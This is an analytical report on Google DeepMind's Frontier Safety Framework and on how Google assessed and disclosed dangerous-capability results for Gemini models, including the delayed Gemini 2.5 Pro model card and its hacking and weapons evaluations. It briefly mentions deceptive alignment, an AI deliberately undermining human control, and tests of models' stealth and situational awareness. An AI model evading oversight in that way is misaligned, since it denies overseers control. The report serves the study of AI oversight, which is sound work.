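# Google DeepMind's published Frontier Safety Framework reports on Gemini models

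## What are critical capability levels, and what did Google say it would publish about them?

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, develops Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. In May 2024 the laboratory published the Frontier Safety Framework, its own rules for detecting and handling the most severe harms that its strongest models might help cause, such as a biological attack or the disruption of critical national infrastructure. The rules are based on critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model may, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

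Between April 2025 and October 2026, Google published documents assessing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon against these levels. Outsiders can rarely rerun the tests, so how much they can learn about an assessment depends on how much evidence and reasoning Google publishes with it.

### Why developers test for dangerous capabilities

Training gives a model a broad range of abilities that developers do not pick one at a time, and the ability that helps a student fix a failed laboratory procedure may also help someone who wants to make a weapon. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind reasoned that a lack of knowledge keeps many biological threats out of reach for non-experts, and that a model offering attack strategies or detailed instructions could remove that obstacle. Uplift is the term for how much better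 a person does with the model than without it. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) expected the danger to come from future models and wrote of risks "beyond those posed by present-day models".

Checking that the finished product refuses bad requests is not enough, because mitigations such as refusal training and filters leave the model's underlying abilities in place. Someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) may be able to remove these safeguards. Developers therefore try to measure what the model could do without them, and then decide how strong the safeguards and the protection against theft have to be.

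METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 that companies write down such rules in advance. The first company did so that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with such a policy.

### From threat model to release decision

The process begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and which steps an AI model could make easier. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyber attacks of the previous 15 years. It split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and asked one or two specialists per attack what each phase had cost. It then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

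Google derives the critical capability level from the threat model and defines it as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. Since version 3.0 of the framework, published in September 2025, a model reaches the level for cyber attacks if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't include a score, so someone has to judge whether a model's test results meet it.

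The results come from early warning evaluations, which are tests aimed at the threat model. For hacking, Google uses its key skills benchmark, a set of exercises covering the skills that serious attacks require. Testers also give the model tools and supporting software, because without them it may look weaker than the systems other people will build with it. Google runs the assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if they show meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance.

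An alert threshold is the result that warns staff a model may be close to a critical level. Google sets it below the critical level because models improve between rounds of testing. Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test again whenever a model's effective compute (a single measure combining model size, data, algorithms and computing power) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The tests were meant to warn staff before a model came within that distance of a critical level. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Later versions give no such figure. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.1 (2026) allows the threshold to draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results, so outsiders cannot assume it is a fixed score.

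Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro was above the alert threshold for hacking but below the critical level. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist of security mitigations against theft of the weights and deployment mitigations such as refusal training, monitoring and account bans. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

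For a model that has reached a critical level, Google must also prepare a safety case, which it defines as "an assessable argument" that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. An internal governance body reviews the case before release and may consider the strength of the safeguards, the scale of the release, the record of past misuse, and what competitors already offer. Google reasons that if a rival's public model is equally capable and less protected, releasing another adds little risk. METR (2025) noted that the field had reached no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

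Under the framework, Google deems the severe risk from a model below every critical capability level (CCL) acceptable on that ground alone, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harm. It does not require a safety case for such a model, though it applies ordinary safeguards to all its models. When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has reached a level, the Gemini 3 Pro report says that Google labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly.

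### Four versions of the rules

Google DeepMind lists four versions on its safety page. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and R&D stands for research and development.

| Version | Date | Risk areas | Disclosure of model results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning R&D | No commitment; Google was "exploring internal policies" on alerting stakeholder bodies |
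| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | CBRN; cyber; machine-learning R&D; deceptive alignment (exploratory) | To government authorities, under conditions |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning R&D; misalignment (exploratory) | To government authorities, under conditions |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning R&D and misalignment, merged | To government authorities, under conditions |

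Version 1.0 of the framework defined autonomy as a model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the autonomy area and moved most of the concern to deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Version 3.0, the September edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), added harmful manipulation, meaning large-scale harm from models that can change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds that trigger assessment and safeguards earlier. Google also reworded individual levels, which later affected its verdict on weapons risk.

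Google also changed its rules on when a release has to wait. In version 1.0 it wrote that if a model hit the warning thresholds before suitable mitigations were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" such a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit that sentence, though Google still makes release conditional on internal approval once a model has reached a critical level. Version 2.0 required this approval only before "general availability", meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to all external deployments, and version 3.1 allows lighter treatment for low-risk ones, such as access for a few trusted testers.

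Google also now discloses less about who makes decisions under the framework. Version 2.0, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), named three internal councils that might approve response plans. The one-paragraph governance section in version 3.1 names none. A reviewer at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, objected in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that readers cannot tell who has the power to block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

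### The disclosure clause

The disclosure clause has barely changed since February 2025. If a model has reached a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this helps the safety of frontier AI. That information may include the model's characteristics, evaluation results and mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality and the protection of proprietary material. Google may also consider telling other external organisations.

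The disclosure conditions exclude models below every critical capability level, as well as models that have reached one if Google is satisfied with their safeguards. Even when a model meets the conditions, the information goes to governments. Google does not promise to publish a model's results in any version of the framework, so it could have followed the disclosure terms without telling the public anything about any Gemini model.

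In practice it has published a good deal. On its safety page, in a copy from July 2026, Google DeepMind tells readers they can see "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans" in its safety reports, with summaries in its model cards. That statement goes well beyond the clause and is a fairer standard for judging the documents.

### Model cards, technical reports and framework reports

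A model card is a short document describing a model's uses, limits and test results. Frontier safety usually takes up a small part of it. A technical report is a longer research paper on how a team built a model or model family and how well it performs, and safety testing is one of many subjects it covers. Framework reports cover only the critical capability levels and give the threat models, tests and results for each risk area.

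Argon's model card has 14 pages and its safety report has 217, according to the blogger thezvi's 2026 review, *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers more than a framework report does, with chapters on general safeguards and a trusted-access programme.

| Date | Document | Kind | Framework version in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | Model card | 2.0 |
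| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 technical report | Technical report | 2.0 |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model card | Model card | 2.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro model card | Model card | 3.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report | Framework report | 3.0 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro model card | Model card | 3.0 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report | Framework report within a wider safety report | 3.1 |

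A verdict of "not reached" in August 2025 and the same verdict in November 2025 are based on differently worded levels, so the framework version matters when comparing two documents.

### Telling an argued conclusion from a bare one

Google asks for an assessable argument only when a model has reached a critical capability level. When Google places a model below these levels, readers have to look for the argument in the published documents. They can check what exactly Google claims, and about which level and model version; what evidence it gives; why that evidence supports the claim; and which doubts remain.

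The answer to the third question is the easiest to leave out. A low score on a set of hacking exercises does not by itself show that a model would be little use to a criminal. Someone has to explain why a model that fails these exercises could not make a real attack much cheaper, and readers can dispute that explanation only if they can read it.

Here is an invented example, first as a bare conclusion and then as the same conclusion argued:

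> "We tested Model X for hacking ability, and it did not reach the critical level."
>
> "Model X did not reach the critical level for hacking. It completed 1 of 20 simulated break-ins, with 50 attempts at each. Our specialists think a tool that cannot finish a break-in saves an attacker little effort, because the final stages take most of the work. We did not test it with an expert guiding it, which might raise the result."

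Anyone who reads only the first sentence can only trust the company or not. The longer version gives a critic details to challenge. Fifty attempts may be too few, the specialists may be wrong about which steps take the most work, and a skilled attacker would certainly steer the tool. The claim could still be false, since a company can answer all four questions and have run its tests badly.

Google should keep some evidence private, such as the questions and answers from a weapons test, because publishing them would give away part of the knowledge the test is meant to protect. But it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from learning the score at which Google sets an alert threshold, or why Google chose that score.

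## Why was the delay of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card criticised?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card or any other safety documentation. It published the card 22 days later, on 16 April, but did not add results against the critical capability levels until 28 April, 34 days after the release. Critics objected to the wait, the lack of detail in the first card, and the absence of information about outside testers. Some accused Google of breaking promises it had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers also accused it of breaking the Seoul promises.

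### The "experimental" release

Google first labelled the model "experimental", but anyone could use it for free from the first day, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. TIME later reported that within days Google extended the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

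On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune magazine that model cards and a report with more safety information were "forthcoming". Neither had appeared a week later, when *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) published the statement. The spokesperson also said that Google had tested the model before release, including with "assurance evaluations", tests by staff outside the development team. The spokesperson did not say whether the British or American government institutes that test AI models had examined this one. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

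Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, gave the news site TechCrunch a fuller explanation on 3 April. According to TIME, she said there was no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google releases such models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, and would publish a model card at the production launch. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

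A release to hundreds of millions of people is hard to call limited. Google also did not improve the model before documenting it. It had renamed the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" by 16 April, but in a footnote to the 9 May edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it identified that preview as the model it by then called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The card published in April therefore described the model released in March, so user feedback cannot explain the 22-day delay.

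### What Google put in the April card

The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has eight pages. Most of them cover the model's inputs and outputs, a general description of its training data, the chips Google trained it on, and a page of benchmark scores. The model scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, against 14.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, it scored 63.8%, against 70.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores like these give a rough idea of general ability, but they don't show how much the model would help someone plan a cyber attack or build a weapon.

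The safety figures came from automated tests of how often the model broke Google's content rules, how it phrased refusals and how well it followed instructions. Google gave each result only as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. For example, violations in text had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, but readers could not tell whether they had fallen from 30% or from 4%.

In May, Google published new figures for the same model, again as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002:

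| Automated test | April card | May card |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | −3.6 points | −7.0 points |
| Violations, several languages | −2.1 points | −2.14 points |
| Violations, image to text | −4.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 points | +5.7 points |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6 points | +4.3 points |

Google said it computed the May figures with "new and improved evaluations" and warned readers not to compare them with earlier cards. The gain in following instructions shrank to about a third of its April size, and the improvement on images almost disappeared. Readers of the April card could not tell how much the figures depended on the choice of test.

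Google gave no numbers for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For the assurance evaluations, it reported only "low violation rates" and an improvement over Gemini 1.5. It named excessive refusals and a sometimes "preachy" tone as the main safety limitations.

The model card mentioned the Frontier Safety Framework in a single bullet point, in a list of the kinds of evaluation Google had done, with a link to version 2.0. Google named no risk area, test, score or alert threshold, and did not say whether the model had reached a critical level. On the first page, it announced further reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

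### Did Google amend the card?

Gülen (2025) reports in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that two of the critics complained Google had not mentioned the framework at all. However, a copy of the card saved on 19 April contains the bullet that mentions it. Google may have added the bullet in the card's first three days, or the critics may have overlooked it.

The saved copy is still dated 16 April and has no update notice, whereas Google marked the May edition as updated. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages on 17 April, but TIME counted eight, which matches the saved copy. An early amendment is possible but unproven, and comparing the saved copy with the archived copy from 17 April that PauseAI links to would help settle this. It would make little difference to the complaint if the card had been amended, because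 a mention of the framework without results gives readers almost nothing to check.

TIME and PauseAI both date the later amendment to 28 April, and TIME describes the amended card as a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. In the 9 May edition, Google wrote that it had corrected its figures for machine-learning research and updated those for deceptive alignment, which supports an earlier date for the first results.

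In the May edition, Google concluded that the model was below every critical level but had passed the company's own alert threshold for help with cyber attacks. People had therefore been using the model for about five weeks before Google told them it had passed that threshold.

### What Wildeford, Woodside and Bankston objected to

According to Gülen, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objected that Google had published so little, and so long after the launch, that nobody could tell whether it was keeping its public promises on safety and security. The April card supports his criticism on the framework, because Google said in it that it had run the evaluations but did not report the results.

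Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, was more concerned with Google's record. He pointed out that the company had last published results of dangerous-capability tests ten months earlier, in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Gülen adds that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model announced the week before, also had no report, though a spokesperson said one was "coming soon". Woodside hoped that Google would begin to publish more often and include evaluations of models it had not yet released.

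Kevin Bankston, senior adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" among companies hurrying models to market. He wrote on X that the results might be missing because Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model" and still hadn't finished in mid-April, or because it had a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all users.

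Doshi's account of experimental releases fits the second explanation better. Google had also said that it completed internal tests before the release, and there is no evidence against that for the ordinary content-safety tests. But Google changed how it described the framework tests. In the April card, it listed them among activities "held prior to release". In the May card, it dropped those words and moved the framework tests to a separate section, where it wrote that tests on the earlier Gemini 2.0 had already made it confident that the new model would probably stay below the critical levels.

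That reasoning relies on the margin Google leaves between its alert thresholds and the critical levels to allow for progress between tests. Google could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on tests of its predecessor and tested the new model afterwards. It could equally have finished the tests in March and reworded the passage because the May card covered two versions of the model. Google gave no dates for the tests, so Bankston's suspicion remains unresolved for the most important ones.

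Bankston also feared that Google's plan to publish a fuller safety report "once per model family" meant it would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions. These are models given extra training for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, and they can behave very differently from the original. Google did not do this in the following months. In May it updated the card for a newer version of 2.5 Pro and repeated some of the hacking tests on that version, and in August it published a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

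### Do the promises cover an experimental release?

In July 2023, at a White House meeting, Google and other leading AI companies promised to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn quote what the reports should include:

- safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where a company can responsibly publish them;
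- major weaknesses that affect what people should use the model for;
- effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment.

The promise covers public releases of sufficiently powerful models, and the wording Nolan and Kahn report has no exception for experimental or preview versions. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn judged that the promise "almost certainly" covered the model, which is hard to dispute given Google's marketing.

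The wording is weaker on timing, because it sets no deadline. Google could argue that it kept the promise late, by publishing capability results on 28 April. It could not argue that the April card kept the promise, because the card lacked both those results and the results of adversarial testing. The exception for irresponsible disclosure doesn't explain why the card left out the capability results, since Google published them 12 days later. A report is also less useful to people deciding whether and how to use a model if they receive it five weeks after they start.

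In October 2023 Google also committed to a voluntary code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. Under the code, companies should report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The April model card covered some of this, though in little detail, so the criticism is weaker for this commitment.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include three promises relevant to this dispute. Signatories would assess a frontier model's risks "before deploying that model" and consider external evaluations "as appropriate". They would tell the public how they carried out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would also explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments"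 take part in assessing risk.

The label "experimental" could matter only to the promise to assess risks before deployment, and only if a company did not count such a release as deployment. But that promise does not mention publishing, and Google said it had done its testing in time. The other two promises, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, do not depend on deployment. Of these two, the promise to explain the role of external actors best supports the critics' case. A company that had used no outside testers could have kept it by saying so, but Google did not answer direct questions on the point. PauseAI accused Google of explicitly violating this promise, and of violating "the spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment.

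### Google's denial and its plan for a technical report

Google rejected the accusations on 17 April. A spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan in an email that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". The spokesperson also said Google would publish a more detailed technical report once it had finished the Gemini 2.5 Pro family and opened it fully to the public. In the card, Google likewise said it would publish one detailed report per model family, and that this one would follow once the 2.5 series was "generally available".

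Google thus planned to publish its fullest account at the same late stage of the launch where version 2.0 of the framework places internal approval. This was consistent with Google's own rules, but the White House promise refers to public releases, and the public had the model in March. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out in June, about three months later.

### The lawmakers' letter

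On 29 August 2025 PauseAI's British branch released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty parliamentarians had signed it by then, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign.

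The signatories accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They rejected the defence that the release was experimental, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense". They also wrote that only a "minimal" model card had appeared a month after the release, which is a fair description of the 16 April card but hardly of the 17-page edition of 28 April. Their complaint about external testing applied to both editions. Google did not mention outside testers in the first and referred to "third party external testers" in the second without naming them. In the 9 May edition, Google wrote that outsiders had tested the model for weapons risks, but it reported only its own results.

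The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and state for each release which governments and independent testers took part and when.

A Google spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson also said that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and other outside testers take part in the "rigorous safety checks" on Google's models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". In April, Google had left questions about AISI unanswered.

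Google gave TIME more detail, naming Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers and saying it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute only after the 25 March release. This provided much of the explanation promised in Seoul, but five months late. It also weakened the company's statement about its safety checks, because the institute's findings cannot have influenced the decision to release the model. Under the Seoul wording, Google could still say that an earlier outside evaluation was not "appropriate". Google did not say when the other three testers had access, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the company examined the model before its public release.

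Google later moved towards some of the lawmakers' demands, though perhaps for other reasons. Version 3.0 of the framework, published less than a month after the letter, extended internal approval to all external deployments. On Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, the card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, the same month the model was released.

Other companies also published late. TIME noted that OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first card. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and still had not published a report at the end of August. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. These delays make Google's conduct less unusual, but they are irrelevant to whether it kept its own promises.

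The Seoul commitments were voluntary, so no government could enforce them. Miller concluded that Britain needed "real regulation". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary when the letter appeared, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the press was reporting that the government was delaying its plans to regulate AI.

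## How did Google argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below every critical level?

Version 2.0 of the framework set seven critical levels: one for weapons, and two each for cyber attacks, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment. In the model card of 9 May 2025, about six weeks after the model's release, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of them. It based this partly on tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and partly on tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0. In the June technical report, Google raised some scores and changed some of its reasons, but kept the same conclusions.

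### The safety-buffer argument

Google calls the distance between an alert threshold and the critical level above it a safety buffer. Its argument from the buffer runs as follows:

1. Each alert threshold lies "significantly below" its critical level.
2. If a model stays under the threshold, no model that Google develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.
3. Gemini 2.0 stayed under the thresholds.
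4. Gemini 2.5 was therefore unlikely to reach a critical level.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Google left the premise about Gemini 2.0 implicit and wrote only that its evaluations of that model "gave us confidence" about the next one.

An alert threshold gives no protection if it is too close to the critical level, or if the tests understate what the model can do. Google published no numerical threshold for any of the seven levels, so readers cannot judge how close each one is to its critical level. To check the tests, Google said, staff looked at the best, median and worst attempts on RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and at one or more attempts from each set of hacking challenges. They used AI to look for obvious cheating, found none, and saw no errors that they believed would invalidate the results. Such checks can catch a broken test but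 are less likely to show that the model would have scored higher with better tools.

The inference from one model to the next assumes that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), a paper by Google's own researchers that the card cites, calls this assumption approximate continuity. Surprises are tolerable if they are rare, moderate in size and confined to narrow skills, because a model that suddenly improves at one task will probably still lack other skills that a real attack requires.

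The evidence in Shah and colleagues' paper supports a wide buffer better than a thin one. In one study they cite, researchers could predict scores on broad benchmarks after a tenfold increase in computing power, but with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Scores on single tasks are harder to predict. Most reported jumps are under 50 points, but in a few cases a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct.

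The assumption also doesn't cover how fast capabilities grow per month. Shah and colleagues expect that AI could speed up AI research, making models improve much faster in calendar time even if progress stays smooth relative to effort and computing power. A buffer designed for a given increase in computing power may therefore be too small if tests follow the calendar. In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind tied its test interval mainly to effective compute. In version 2.0, it promised only to test "regularly", and in the 2025 card Google referred to a "regular cadence" without specifying the interval.

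New training methods are another weak point in the forecast from Gemini 2.0. Shah and colleagues think a new method is unlikely to cause a sudden leap, but they do not rule it out. Google did change its methods between the two generations. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, says Google built "thinking" into the 2.5 series across all domains, training the models to reason at length before answering. Google had previously offered this in an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The report describes "marked improvements across the board" over Gemini 2.0 Pro and gives them as the reason for running the full suite of tests. In Shah and colleagues' account, improvement across the board is what makes a sudden jump dangerous. Google was right to test again, and those tests deserve more weight than the forecast.

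The premise about Gemini 2.0 is hardest to assess for deceptive alignment. Google wrote that it had improved those tests so much since evaluating Gemini 2.0 that the results were no longer comparable, so its confidence in this area came from tests it had since replaced. Google had no dedicated test of whether a model could speed up AI research, and its confidence there came from tests designed for another critical level.

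In May, Google wrote that if a model stayed under the threshold, "we can assume" that models developed before the next round would not reach the critical level. In June it wrote that such models were "unlikely" to reach it. The later wording is easier to defend, since a model could still reach the level unexpectedly despite the buffer.

### What the hacking alert changed

The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for one of the two hacking levels, Cyber Uplift Level 1. This was the first alert Google reported in its documents on the 2.5 series. Google thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach the critical level itself.

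The alert is consistent with the safety-buffer argument. Google designed the buffer to catch a model that had passed the threshold but not the level, and it judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was such a model. But once a model has crossed the threshold, its results give no reassurance about its successor, so the argument no longer worked for this level. Google acknowledged this when it released an updated version on 6 May, and it repeated the key skills benchmark, its newer set of hacking challenges, on that version.

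For the other six levels, Google relied on the March results. It did not repeat the weapons tests, RE-Bench, the deception tests or its older suite of hacking challenges. The May column of the summary table has "N/A" for weapons, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, beside verdicts of "CCL not reached".

The May version differed from the March one mainly in coding, a skill that matters for both hacking and machine-learning research. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, while its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 63.8% to 63.2%. A buffer should cover changes this small. Google's decision not to repeat every test was reasonable if the March model was well under the other thresholds, but readers cannot tell whether it was.

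| Test | March version | May version | June technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key skills, easy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Key skills, medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Key skills, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Older hacking suite, easy | 75 of 76 | Not repeated | 74 of 76 |
| Older hacking suite, medium | 10 of 13 | Not repeated | 11 of 13 |
| Older hacking suite, hard | 1 of 13 | Not repeated | 1 of 13 |
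| RE-Bench | 0.73 on average | Not repeated | Best runs at 50–125% of the best human solutions |
| Stealth | 2 of 5 | Not repeated | 2 of 5, March version |
| Situational awareness | 2 of 11 | Not repeated | 2 of 11, March version |
| Weapons questions | Experts' judgement | Not repeated | Experts' judgement |

Google's response plan included more frequent tests and faster work on mitigations. Google published neither the full plan nor the closer assessment that the framework requires after an alert. In the June report, Google said it was still "putting in place" the plan, but that no model had reached the level in the additional tests.

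### Hacking

Both sets of hacking challenges are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Google rates easy challenges at the level of a college student, medium ones at the level of a graduate student, and hard ones at the level of an experienced security professional. The key skills benchmark contains 48 challenges from an outside vendor that cover reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using existing tools, and avoiding detection during and after an attack.

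To reach Cyber Uplift Level 1, a model must help with high-impact attacks enough to cut their cost at least tenfold compared with using 2024 AI tools. In May, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached this level because it still struggled with most of the hard challenges, which Google considered representative of real attacks.

That reason could be sound. If a model removed 80% of the cost of an attack, the cost would fall only fivefold. A tenfold reduction requires removing 90%, which a model that fails at the hard parts cannot do if those parts make up more than 10% of the cost. But Google did not estimate that share in the card, so a reader cannot work out the reduction in cost from a score of 4 out of 12 on the hard challenges.

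By June the model had solved 6 of the 12 challenges, a result Google called "surprisingly high". Google had allowed it 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, against 10 to 30 for the other models in the comparison. Google still concluded that the model was below the critical level, but now said it struggled with "many" hard challenges instead of "most". Both conclusions may well have been right, but Google never said how many hard challenges a model would have to solve for it to conclude otherwise.

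*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) made this objection about Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before the June report appeared. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, accepted that Google's hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. But he pointed out that Google had given neither its thresholds nor the results that would change its conclusion. The June scores strengthen his objection.

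The other hacking level, Cyber Autonomy Level 1, covers models that can drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organisations with "a limited security posture", for instance by fully automating them. In May, Google again argued that the model struggled with the hardest challenges. In June, it argued that the model could not consistently complete roughly half of the medium and hard challenges.

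Google's reason fits this level poorly. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of the framework that people with limited expertise can already attack poorly defended organisations, so a model that fails at professional-level challenges might still make such attacks much cheaper. Google argued that poor scores on the older suite rule out full automation, but by June it considered the easy and medium parts largely "saturated", meaning that the model had solved nearly all of them. That left only the hard part to support the argument, and Google found that part so difficult that it gave "little signal" of change between generations. A more relevant test would have required the model to carry out a whole attack on a weakly protected network.

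Outside testers came closer to this. According to the June report, they used simulated company networks with realistic software flaws and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a capable model for cybersecurity tasks. Google gave no scores from their work and did not relate it to either hacking level.

### Weapons

To reach the critical level for weapons, a model must "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific procedures, substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro multiple-choice questions from three external benchmarks and asked specialists to assess its answers to open-ended questions about steps toward an attack.

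Google treats the multiple-choice questions as a screen. They test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack, so a model that fails them is less likely to be dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not fail them, and it scored significantly higher than every earlier Gemini model on all six sets that Google reported.

Google compared these scores only with those of its own models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added results from human experts. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three of the six sets and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test, in which they had to find all the correct answers instead of one. Even so, the screen could no longer rule out danger. Reed and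 colleagues also noted that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had named no concrete result that would have changed its conclusion.

The verdict therefore depended on the open-ended questions. Google's specialists found that the model gave accurate and detailed answers, some of them "potentially actionable", and that it could lower barriers at several stages of an attack. But they concluded that it did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", and Google gave this as its reason for placing the model below the level.

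The critical level requires significant assistance, which a model can give without completing every stage. It might save an attacker months on the easier steps, or help often enough at a bottleneck, a step that stops most people who attempt it, that some attempts succeed. Google's reasoning is strongest if a model cannot get a novice past a bottleneck, because its help with the other steps may then be worth little. But Google did not explain why anything short of consistent or complete help falls below the level. It also did not publish scores, name the stages or say how many specialists took part. Publishing the number of specialists would not be dangerous, though publishing some of the other details would be.

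Google added that much of what the model offered was already available from Gemini 2.0. This is irrelevant to the critical level, which is defined by comparing the attacker with someone who has no generative AI. Google also made the relevant comparison, with ordinary internet search, and found only "incremental uplift". It did not report any trial in which people attempted a task with and without the model.

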